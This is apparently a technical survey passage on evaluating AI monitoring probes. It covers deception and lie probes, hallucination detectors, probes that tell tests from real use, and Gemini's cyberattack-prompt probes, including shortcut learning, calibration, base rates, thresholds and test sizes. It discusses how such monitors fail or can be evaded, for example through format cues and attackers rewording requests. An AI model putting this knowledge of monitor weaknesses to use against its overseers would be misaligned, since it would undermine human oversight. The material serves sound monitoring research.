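On Llama, all the earlier probes except self-description scored below 0.5 on the compliance test. Self-description scored 0.96, but this is weak evidence in its favor because it ranks answers backward in the first test. The other scores are probably low because developers train models to be honest, so a lie usually also breaks an instruction. The result varies by model, with DolusChat scoring 0.03 on Llama but 0.99 on Gemma 3. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three reversed tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 with the shared persona prompt. Some other shortcut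 may be responsible, or the probe may track the persona's view, in which the flat-earther's lie is the statement that the Earth is round.

The new probe's training data adds examples in which truth and obedience conflict. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question, then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" gets the honest label, even though the model gives more than 99% of the probability to "No". The probe's near-perfect scores on the reversed tests are unsurprising, because its designers built the training data to remove those shortcuts. The persona results are better evidence. Adding the conflicting examples raised the shared-prompt AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 on Llama.

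The probes also use different layers and tokens, so the training data does not explain every difference. In the first test, reading the truth probe at the token that ends the reply, instead of the last token of the statement, raised its score from 0.63 to 0.90 with no change to the data.

### Benchmarks that reveal the false answer

Hallucination detectors look for fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Many of their benchmarks supply a correct and a false answer to each question instead of recording what a model says. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six benchmarks with a baseline that uses no internal signals and instead measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

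The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for this baseline and two probes. SAPLMA is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. DRIFT is a new probe that uses changes in the activations between four upper layers.

| Benchmark | Source of the answers | Text baseline | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal | Supplied | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
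| MedHallu | Supplied | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | Written by a model | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Written by a model | n/a | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A method that only matches the text baseline may be detecting differences in wording, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu go too far in arguing that it must be, because two scores can have the same AUROC for different reasons. SAPLMA's result on HaluEval also shows that a probe can miss a cue that gives a text baseline almost perfect performance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's rerun of HaluEval is more convincing, because DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead of using supplied ones. The rerun also changed the kinds of error in the data, so the supplied answers may not account for the whole drop.

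The best evidence that probes can detect hallucinations comes from HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged an AUROC of 0.88 over 12 models. The paper reports the text-only baseline inconsistently, as 0.77 in the main results and about 0.50 in a figure, but the probes add a useful amount even over 0.77. The conclusion that no method works on RAGTruth is less secure, because a method based on activation variance has an AUROC of 0.78 in the main results.

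Length can reveal the label even when a model writes its own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more elaborate detectors. Scoring a detector separately on answers of similar length tests whether it relies on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector based on internal signals and finds an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in each of four length bands, so length can't explain most of the detector's performance. The AUROC is 0.87 in the longest tenth of answers, but that group contains only 31 answers.

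### What each check rules out

| Check | What a good result rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline near 0.5 | Any cue in the text that the baseline can use | The baseline may be too simple to find the cue |
| Holding out whole scenarios | Recognition of near-copies or of one scenario's details | All scenarios may share a shortcut, such as an instruction to lie |
| Holding out one source or type of error | Features peculiar to that source or type | The remaining sources may have the same flaw |
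| Matched negatives | False alarms caused by the feature they share with positives | The probe may miss positives without that feature |
| Crossing the shortcut with the label | Reliance on that shortcut, in either direction | Another shortcut may take its place |

A text-only baseline is the easiest check, and a fine-tuned language model makes a stricter baseline than a word count. A high baseline score is more worrying when the probe is supposed to detect something the text does not reveal, such as a hidden belief. If the target is a property of the input, such as high stakes, a high score does not mean that the data are bad.

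Results are often much worse on a held-out source than on a random split. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one benchmark and tested it on the others. The version trained on HaluBench had an AUROC of 0.80 on that benchmark and 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five. Goel and colleagues succeeded on types of arithmetic error held out of training, which rules out a separate cue for each type. However, all five types came from the same templates, so they could still share a cue.

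Matched negatives measure false alarms directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standards of evidence in misalignment research, describes honest examples that look like deception. In some, the user asks for sarcasm or only wrong answers. In others, the model recites or translates a deceptive line that someone else wrote. The Apollo probes often flagged these examples, so the probes respond to false or deceptive-sounding content even when the model has no intent to deceive.

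Crossing is the most informative check for a shortcut that researchers already suspect. It requires positive and negative examples both with and without the shortcut. In the invented dataset, keeping 100 requests from each of the four cells lowers the word's AUROC to 0.5 but discards 1,600 of the 2,000 requests. Giving each request in the two small cells nine times the weight also lowers it to 0.5 and keeps all the data.

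*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied format and context independently to examine probes that distinguish tests from real use. The usual training data consists of exam questions and ordinary chats, so format alone separates the classes. Devbunova added chat-like test prompts, taken from the opening lines of dialogues in a test dataset, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite real user requests as exam questions. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

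| Training data | Exam questions | Test dialogues | Real chats | Real chats rewritten as exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and real chats only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned format rather than length or formal wording. Devbunova matched the lengths of the exam questions and real chats, and real chats rewritten in an academic tone stayed near 0%. This supports the earlier suspicion that Nguyen and colleagues' probe may respond partly to formatting, although they trained it on different data.

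Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognize context, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test dialogues all come from one dataset, and the rows were split randomly into training and test sets. The opening line of a dialogue contains little that would mark it as a test, so a perfect score suggests that the probe recognizes the dataset. Testing the probe on dialogues and exams from datasets left out of training would be a simple check.

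Training on more varied text can also help when researchers do not know which shortcut a probe might learn. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutral text fail after trivial changes in style, and that adding four styles to the training data helped them generalize to styles absent from it.

### When a shortcut is harmless

One could argue that a monitor only has to predict the label, by whatever means. If false answers are also longer in deployment, a probe that responds to length will catch them. The relationship between length and hallucination can be strong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

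Removing a shortcut can also lower a probe's score on data where the shortcut holds. When each answer followed its own prompt, RepE scored 0.98 on Gemma 3, compared with 0.95 for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* suggests that a probe that detects deceptive instructions could be useful for flagging a model that has been given them, even when its answer is correct. A developer concerned only about customers who instruct a model to deceive could reasonably keep that shortcut, but the same probe would be a poor choice for finding a model that deceives on its own.

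So the reply is right if the shortcut predicts the label about as well in use as it did in training, and is likely to keep doing so. Vocabulary is unlikely to stay predictive, because attackers can change their words once they suspect a filter. Length is safer, because hallucination isn't an attempt to avoid detection, but a developer who trains the model to give shorter answers could weaken the link between length and hallucination without noticing.

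The relationship also has to hold for each important kind of case. *HalluCXR* (2026) tests models that interpret chest X-rays. Answer length alone predicts hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.84, and adding confidence and the type of question raises this only to 0.86. But on specific questions with short answers, length has an AUROC of 0.45, so it would not help a hospital that mostly asks such questions. If length works for a hospital's questions, counting characters is simpler than training a probe, and the staff can see why an answer was flagged.

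A probe with an acceptable overall false positive rate can also make most of its errors on one group of users. Suppose a biology company receives 10,000 harmless requests a day, 500 of them from virologists, and a probe flags 60% of the virologists' requests and 1% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is (300 + 95) / 10,000, or about 4%, but virologists receive about three quarters of the false alarms. To find this problem before deployment, the company needs to measure the false positive rate separately on a test set of harmless requests from virologists.

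## Calibration, base rates and decision thresholds

The chance that an alarm is right depends partly on how common real cases are, so it can't be calculated from the false positive rate alone. A probe's score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance only if about 90% of the cases with that score are real.

### Measuring calibration

An estimator is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the replies it scores near 0.8 are lies. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and average the gaps between scores and outcomes:

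$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

$n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number of cases, $\bar{p}_b$ is the bin's mean score and $\bar{y}_b$ is its share of positives. With two bins, the ten invented replies from the first section, four of which are lies, give the following.

| Bin | Replies | Mean score | Share of lies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
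| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0.822 | 0.60 | 0.222 |
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 0.276 | 0.20 | 0.076 |

The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.149. With ten bins it rises to 0.255 for the same scores, because most bins then hold a single reply. The lie rate in such a bin is either 0 or 1, so it can't match a score of 0.62. ECE values are therefore comparable only when they use the same bins and each bin contains many cases.

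The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the ten replies is 0.199, where lower is better. An estimator that always output 0.4, the true share of lies, would get 0.24. The Brier score improves both when estimates are better calibrated and when they separate lies from honest replies more clearly, whereas ECE measures only calibration.

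Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score can both make a poor estimator of rare events look good. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, an estimator that always answers 0.1% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.001, but it can't distinguish lies from honest replies. For rare events, a developer should check calibration among the highest scores, because decisions depend on those scores.

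### Calibration without ranking

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations in 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The six include a self-report and two methods that sample several answers from the model, but no activation probe.

| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model's rating of its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
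| Self-consistency | Disagreement among five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment | Whether a text classifier finds support for the claims | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | How many different meanings five sampled answers have | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Language-model judge | Share of claims the judge considers unsupported | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval | Whether retrieved documents support the claims | 0.454 | 0.510 |

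Semantic entropy was by far the best calibrated method, but it could barely rank hallucinated answers above correct ones. About 56% of the answers were hallucinated, so giving every answer a score of 0.56 would have produced an even lower expected calibration error (ECE).

Self-consistency had the opposite problem, with scores far too low to use as probabilities. The models hallucinated in 36% of the eighth of answers with the lowest scores, which averaged 0.07, and in 73% of the eighth with the highest scores, which averaged 0.43. The order of the scores is still informative, since hallucination was more common among the answers with the highest scores.

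The 0.083 is questionable because Cherif used the labels to choose the direction of the semantic entropy scores. The scores originally ranked the answers slightly backward, so Cherif replaced each score $s$ with $1 - s$. Cherif says this doesn't affect calibration, but it does, because it turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. The results for the other methods still show that scores can rank answers usefully even when they are poorly calibrated.

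### Base rates and false alarms

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose a company uses it on a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are high-stakes. The probe would flag 430 of those and 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only about 4% of the 10,420 flagged conversations would be high-stakes.

This share is called precision. With a base rate of $\pi$, it is

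$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

| Base rate | Alarms that are right, at 43% TPR and 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

The first row corresponds to the researchers' test sets, in which half the examples were high-stakes. Precision measured on such data is almost meaningless for a deployment where high-stakes cases are rare.

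Catching more cases would improve precision much less than raising fewer false alarms. The best language-model judge caught 55% of cases at the same FPR, and its precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 5.2%. For half of the probe's alarms to be right at that base rate and a TPR of 43%, its FPR would have to fall to 0.043%, or about one false alarm per 2,300 harmless conversations.

A precision of 4% can still be useful. The company has to examine about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, and each is roughly 40 times as likely to be high-stakes as a random one. But the probe would miss 570 of the 1,000 real cases. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter for internal review could reasonably accept an FPR of 20% to 40%, at which the probe catches many more cases. In this example, that would send 200,000 to 400,000 harmless conversations a day to the second stage, so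 the second stage would also have to be inexpensive to run.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

A probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives learns probabilities for a world in which half of all cases are positive. Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a case is positive, $p/(1-p)$, are the product of two factors. One is the evidence, meaning how much more common such activations are among positives than among negatives. The other is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. If only the base rate changes, then

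$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

With balanced training data, where the prior odds are 1, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 9/999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

| Score after balanced training | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
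|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

The 0.9% applies to a score of exactly 0.9, while the 4% in the earlier example is an average over every score above the threshold.

For a linear probe, the correction adds $\ln(1/999) = -6.9$ to the constant $b$ and leaves the weights unchanged. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC and the trade-off between TPR and FPR stay the same. The same formula works for a probe trained with classes reweighted to count equally, since the old prior odds are then also 1.

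The correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated, and it is very sensitive to errors in scores near 1. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 hardly matters on balanced data, but the correction turns 0.99 into 9% and 0.999 into 50%. To check that a score of 0.999 is accurate, a researcher would need thousands of cases with scores that high, because only one in 1,000 of them should be negative.

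Correcting for a new base rate also assumes that positives and negatives each look the same in use as they did in training, and that only their proportions differ. This assumption fails if a company's harmless traffic includes many requests from virologists but the training data contained few, or if an attacker rewords requests to evade the probe. In both cases, the same activations are stronger or weaker evidence than they were in training, and adjusting the base rate doesn't correct for that.

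Finally, the developer has to know the new base rate. For rare events, an error in the base rate carries over almost in full. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.9 means 0.09%. Labeling 10,000 random conversations at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would yield only about ten positives. In principle, a developer could estimate the base rate without labels, from the share $q$ of conversations that the probe flags:

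$$\pi = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example, $q$ is 1.042%, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the developer believed the FPR was 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would be negative. This method is practical only when real cases are common compared with false alarms.

### How the dataset distorts the scores

The distortion from balancing the classes is easier to undo than those from other choices, because the researcher knows the original proportions.

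Dropping ambiguous cases makes the negatives in the dataset easier to classify than those in real traffic. Suppose one harmless conversation in ten is borderline, and the probe flags 10% of the borderline ones and 1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate would be 1.9%, and only 2.2% of the alarms in the earlier example would be correct. The borderline conversations may also get extreme scores, since the probe wasn't trained on any. McKenzie and colleagues dropped such cases from their test data as well as their training data, so their results don't measure this effect.

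Noisy labels pull calibrated scores toward the middle. Suppose a judge labels a share $\varepsilon_+$ of true positives as negative and a share $\varepsilon_-$ of true negatives as positive, at random. For a case whose true probability is $p$, a probe that is perfectly calibrated to the judge's labels gives

$$s = (1-\varepsilon_+)\,p + \varepsilon_-\,(1-p)$$

If both error rates are 10%, the scores can only range from 0.1 to 0.9. Correcting for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers the highest score to about 0.009, even for a reply that is certainly a lie. A developer who knows the error rates can solve the equation for $p$ before applying the base-rate correction. But real judges make systematic mistakes, which a probe can learn as if they were correct.

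Error rates of this size are realistic. The faulty answer keys that Cooney and colleagues found in an earlier lie dataset come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. When a model checked WMDP, it marked 20% of the answer keys as wrong and another 10% of the questions as having several acceptable answers or none. Manual spot checks found a similar error rate.

The rule for assigning labels can also differ between training and use. McKenzie and colleagues used a confidence cut-off of 8 for the training prompts but 6 for the outside data, so the outside texts could be less clear-cut. If a company treated a stakes rating of 6 as serious, its rule would differ even more from the one used in training, because the training data contained no prompts with that rating.

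The difference can also lie in what the label describes. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained some of the probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* on BeaverTails, which labels each question and answer together, but these probes read only the question. A harmful question that a model safely refused can be labelled "safe", so a calibrated probe would estimate how often such questions received harmful answers, which depends on which models answered them. Oldfield and colleagues therefore treat the labels as only a noisy proxy for whether the question is harmful.

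McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes' scores with GPT-4o's ratings on the six outside datasets and found that the probes consistently underestimated the stakes. This may be because danger is less explicit in real texts than in synthetic ones. Class balance probably isn't the cause, because the test sets were half high-stakes and GPT-4o had written the training prompts in pairs. Calibration was especially poor on social media posts about mental health, where the probes also ranked the texts badly, and on doctor-patient conversations, where the bins shared only 86 test cases. Most of the language-model judges were poorly calibrated too.

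Part of the gap may come from what the scores are compared with. The calibration plots label the observed value as a mean stakes rating. If this is a rescaled 1-to-10 rating, a harmless text rated 2 counts as about 0.2, and a correct score near 0 would look too low.

In an online summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues write that underestimation is not necessarily a problem for filtering but would need correction before the scores guide decisions that affect users. That correction raises the scores, while correcting for a rare base rate lowers them, usually by much more. For example, suppose 70% of the texts scored 0.5 on a balanced test set are high-stakes. Recalibration raises their score to 0.7, and adjusting for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 then lowers it to about 0.002.

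### Choosing a threshold

A developer with calibrated probabilities can set the threshold from the costs. Suppose reviewing a flagged conversation costs \$1 and catching a real case saves \$500. If $p$ is the probability that the case is real, a review is worthwhile when $500p$ is more than 1, so the threshold is 0.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that probability corresponds to a score of about 0.67 from a probe trained on balanced data. A developer who treated the raw scores as probabilities would set the threshold at 0.002 and probably flag nearly everything.

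A threshold based on the FPR doesn't require calibrated scores. For a 1% FPR, the developer scores a set of harmless replies and picks the value that only 1% of the scores exceed. An error in this calculation affected one of the best-known results on deception probes. The 2025 study that introduced the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% FPR. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless replies. With the correct threshold, the TPR on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

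A threshold set on pooled tokens can flag too many harmless replies when long replies dominate the pool. Suppose 950 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and 50 have 10 tokens each, all scoring 1. Only 500 of the 190,500 tokens score 1, or 0.26%, so a threshold just above 0 seems to keep false alarms well below 1%. But it flags all 50 short replies, or 5% of the harmless replies. The error is easy to detect by counting how many harmless replies the final threshold flags.

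Even a correctly calculated threshold may not work on new data. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 prompts labeled harmful or harmless. On prompts held out from the training file, linear probes on four models had F1 scores of 95% to 98%. On the dataset's separate test set, the scores were only 83% to 88%. More complex classifiers fell by similar amounts, so the drop probably comes from a difference between the two sets of prompts, not from the simplicity of the linear probe.

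An F1 score of 88% can also correspond to very low precision in deployment. If precision and recall were both 88% on a balanced test set, the false positive rate would be 12%. At a base rate of 1 in 100, only 7% of alarms would be correct.

*HalluScan* shows a similar effect when the base rate really does change. The models hallucinated in 93% of their answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, but in only 2.5% of answers to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on TruthfulQA and applied it to ARC-Challenge, where the six methods averaged an F1 of 0.06. Flagging every answer would have given 0.05. Even on TruthfulQA, the methods averaged 0.85, below the 0.96 from flagging every answer. These F1 scores therefore mostly reflect how common hallucinations were.

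A cascade also needs a different threshold, used to select the cases uncertain enough for further checking. In Oldfield and colleagues' cascade, the first stage is a linear probe, and later stages add terms that combine several activations. A case leaves the cascade as soon as its probability falls outside a chosen band, such as 0.1 to 0.9. McKenzie and colleagues center their uncertain range on the median score because their probes' scores ran low. An operator can track the median from recent scores without labels.

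Both rules suit balanced test sets better than real traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first cascade would classify a case that scores 0.95 as harmful, even though its corrected probability is only 1.9%. In the second, the median would be the score of a typical harmless conversation. If the operator sent the middle 40% of cases to the judge, nearly all the conversations it reviewed would be harmless. It would not review the highest-scoring conversations, which include most of the harmful ones and the worst false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this kind of routing for a deployed system.

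### Recalibrating on held-out data

Recalibration replaces each score with a better probability, using labeled cases that the probe did not train on. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

$$p' = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha z + \beta)$$

Here $z$ is the probe's score before the sigmoid. A value of $\alpha$ below 1 makes overconfident scores less extreme, and $\beta$ shifts all scores up or down. The base-rate correction is the special case in which $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ comes from the prior odds instead of from data. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it needs relatively few labels. The average predicted probability matches the share of positives in the data used for fitting, but the method doesn't guarantee calibration at each score, or any calibration on new data.

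Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a logistic curve and requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbors whenever the average label would fall as the score rises. For the ten invented replies, the fitted curve has four steps.

| Original scores | Labels, in order | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.17, 0.31 | honest, honest, honest | 0 |
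| 0.40, 0.45, 0.62 | lie, honest, honest | 1/3 |
| 0.74, 0.88, 0.91 | lie, lie, honest | 2/3 |
| 0.96 | lie | 1 |

The new probabilities match the labels perfectly on these ten replies, but they are plainly overfitted, because only one lie supports treating a score of 0.96 as certainty. With enough data, isotonic regression approaches any true relationship that never decreases, while Platt scaling does so only if the relationship has the logistic shape. Platt scaling is still usually safer when there are few labels.

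The detector in Badu's (2026) *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* uses changes in activations between successive layers to estimate whether an answer is false. Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.142 to 0.031 and its Brier score from 0.188 to 0.124. However, the paper applies the fitted values, $\alpha = 1.24$ and $\beta = -0.12$, to an average score between 0 and 1, which can only produce probabilities from 0.47 to 0.75. That range is hard to reconcile with such a low Brier score. The calibration and test data also came from random splits of the same datasets. Badu reports that the detector loses less than 3.5 percentage points of AUROC on other models and domains, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so the recalibrated probabilities could still be inaccurate there.

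Calibration on one kind of data may not hold on another. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), for example, was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Recalibrating McKenzie and colleagues' probe on more synthetic prompts would probably not have corrected its underestimation, because the problem appeared on outside texts. The probe's calibration curves also differed among the six outside datasets, so a single logistic curve could not have corrected them all.

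A developer needs labeled cases from the setting where the probe will be used, but when the outcome is rare, a random sample contains too few positives. A better plan is to label all of the highest-scoring cases and a random 1% of the rest, then give each of the randomly chosen cases 100 times the weight. The weighted sample represents the full traffic and includes many more positives than a random sample of the same size. However, it can miss kinds of harm that the probe scores low, unless the random part is large.

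### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a cut-off that guarantees a maximum error rate, without turning scores into probabilities. The guarantee holds for any probe, however badly calibrated.

For false alarms, a developer scores $n$ held-out harmless cases and sets the threshold at the $k$-th highest score. A new harmless case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n + 1$ cases, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most

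$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

With 999 harmless cases and the threshold at the tenth highest score, this is 10/1,000, or 1%.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For one particular set of 999 cases, the true FPR could easily be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The 1% is also an average over harmless cases, so the rate for virologists could be much higher if they are a small share of the traffic. A separate threshold for virologists would fix this, but it would need its own calibration data.

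A developer can use the same reasoning to limit missed cases. With ten confirmed cases of sabotage, the developer could set the threshold at the lowest score among them. The chance that an eleventh case of the same kind scores below all ten is 1/11, so the expected TPR is at least 10/11, or about 91%. This method doesn't limit the FPR, which could be very high.

Some conformal methods return a set of possible labels instead of a yes or no, typically with a guarantee that the set contains the correct label in at least 90% of cases. This overall guarantee is nearly useless for rare events. If 1 in 1,000 responses is dishonest, always answering "honest" would be right 99.9% of the time. Developers should use the version that calibrates positives and negatives separately.

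A conformal threshold set only from harmless cases keeps its guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate when the base rate changes, as long as the distribution of harmless cases stays the same. It loses that guarantee if the distribution changes, for example because a new group of customers arrives or the monitored model starts writing in a different style. The threshold also doesn't guarantee precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which still depends on the base rate.

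### How many harmless cases a test needs

Suppose a probe raises no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless cases. If its true FPR were $f$, the chance of this result would be $(1-f)^n$. The highest $f$ that the result doesn't reject at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer whose probe raises no false alarms in 3,000 test cases can claim a false positive rate of at most about 0.1%. If the probe raises any, the developer needs more cases to support the same claim.

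| False alarms in the test | Harmless cases needed to support an FPR below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 3 | about 775 | about 7,750 |
| 10 | about 1,700 | about 17,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good probe can easily fail a test that small. If the true FPR is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases is 22%. With 30,000 cases, the developer can allow up to 20 false alarms, and the same probe passes 92% of the time. The earlier example needed an FPR of 0.043% for half of the alarms to be right. Supporting that claim takes about 7,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

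Many published tests are much smaller. The doctor-patient test set of McKenzie and colleagues has 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes. One false alarm among those 43 is already an FPR of 2.3%, so a result at a 1% FPR must have no false alarms. Seeing none in 43 conversations supports only the claim that the true FPR is below about 7%.

The cases also have to be independent. In a dataset like FIBS, where one conversation can become four rows, 3,000 honest rows may come from only 1,500 conversations. If the probe reacts to the conversation rather than the added question, the test supports an FPR of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Trying many probes on the same harmless cases and keeping the best also weakens the claim, because that probe may have avoided false alarms by luck.

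At such low rates, labeling errors can be more common than false alarms. If the 0.74% error rate of the FIBS labels applied to the rows labeled honest, a probe that caught 90% of the mislabeled lies would appear to have an FPR of at least 0.67%, even if it never flagged an honest reply. A developer who wants to support a claim of a 0.1% FPR should therefore check every apparent false alarm by hand, which takes little work because a good probe raises few of them.

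## Evidence from probes built for deployed models

A developer with a deployed model can test a probe on a much larger volume of harmless traffic than most published studies have used, and can measure how much the probe saves. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a detailed account of probes built for their own products. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognize prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

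### The Gemini data

The Gemini probe reads only the prompt and any earlier turns, at a layer halfway through the model. The listed training set is small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

Hard negatives are harmless examples that closely resemble positives. They are especially common in cybersecurity, because people who defend a system ask about the same weaknesses as people who attack it. Examples include requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened or to check one's own code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training sites. Experts in the field collected and labeled the short examples. The multi-turn ones are synthetic conversations that seem to be leading to an attack but never include one. Kramár and colleagues say they trained on both kinds, but their list of training set sizes includes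 neither, so it is unclear how many they used.

| Kind of prompt | Correct label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Harmless | yes | yes | yes |
| Hard negatives, short | Harmless | yes | no | yes |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | Harmless | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary, long | Harmless | no | no | yes |
| Attacks, short | Attack | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks, multi-turn | Attack | yes | no | yes |
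| Attacks, long | Attack | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | Attack | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | Attack | no | no | yes |

The ordinary short prompts also differ between splits. Real traffic for training came from one Google product, and real traffic for validation and testing came from another. Validation used only non-coding prompts and testing used only coding prompts.

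Each probe's threshold was chosen using validation data, with the false positive rate on ordinary prompts weighted 10 times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as the false positive rate on hard negatives. These weights reflect the rarity of real attacks.

### Long prompts

The long test prompts surround a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, as in a small open model, one layer's activations for a million tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes. The long training data did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerators, and moving it in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for a pooling method that would let a probe trained on short prompts work on long ones.

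Averaging a probe's scores across tokens dilutes a short harmful passage, and attention weighting only partly corrects this. Suppose a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens whose attention scores ($q \cdot h$) are 5 higher than those of the other tokens. Each harmful token then gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. If each harmful token contributes +5 before weighting and each harmless one contributes −1, the probe's overall score still depends heavily on the prompt's length.

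| Tokens in the prompt | Share of attention on the harmful tokens | Attention-weighted score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | +3.5 | +5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | −0.98 | +5 |

The harmful tokens would need scores 10.8 higher than the rest to keep half the attention in the longer prompt. Training on short prompts does not require a probe to learn such a large difference.

Using the maximum token score avoids dilution, but stray high scores become a serious problem in very long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by mistake, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a million-token prompt has a 63% chance.

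Kramár and colleagues' selected probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of those averages:

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is a token's attention weight and $v_j$ is its contribution. Harmless text outside a window can't dilute its score. A single stray token usually has to outweigh its neighbors to set off an alarm, though it can do so alone if it gets nearly all the attention weight in its window.

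### Errors by type of prompt

The table gives error rates in percent for four pooling methods and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge. The probe in the maximum column was trained with attention and uses a maximum only at test time.

| Kind of prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
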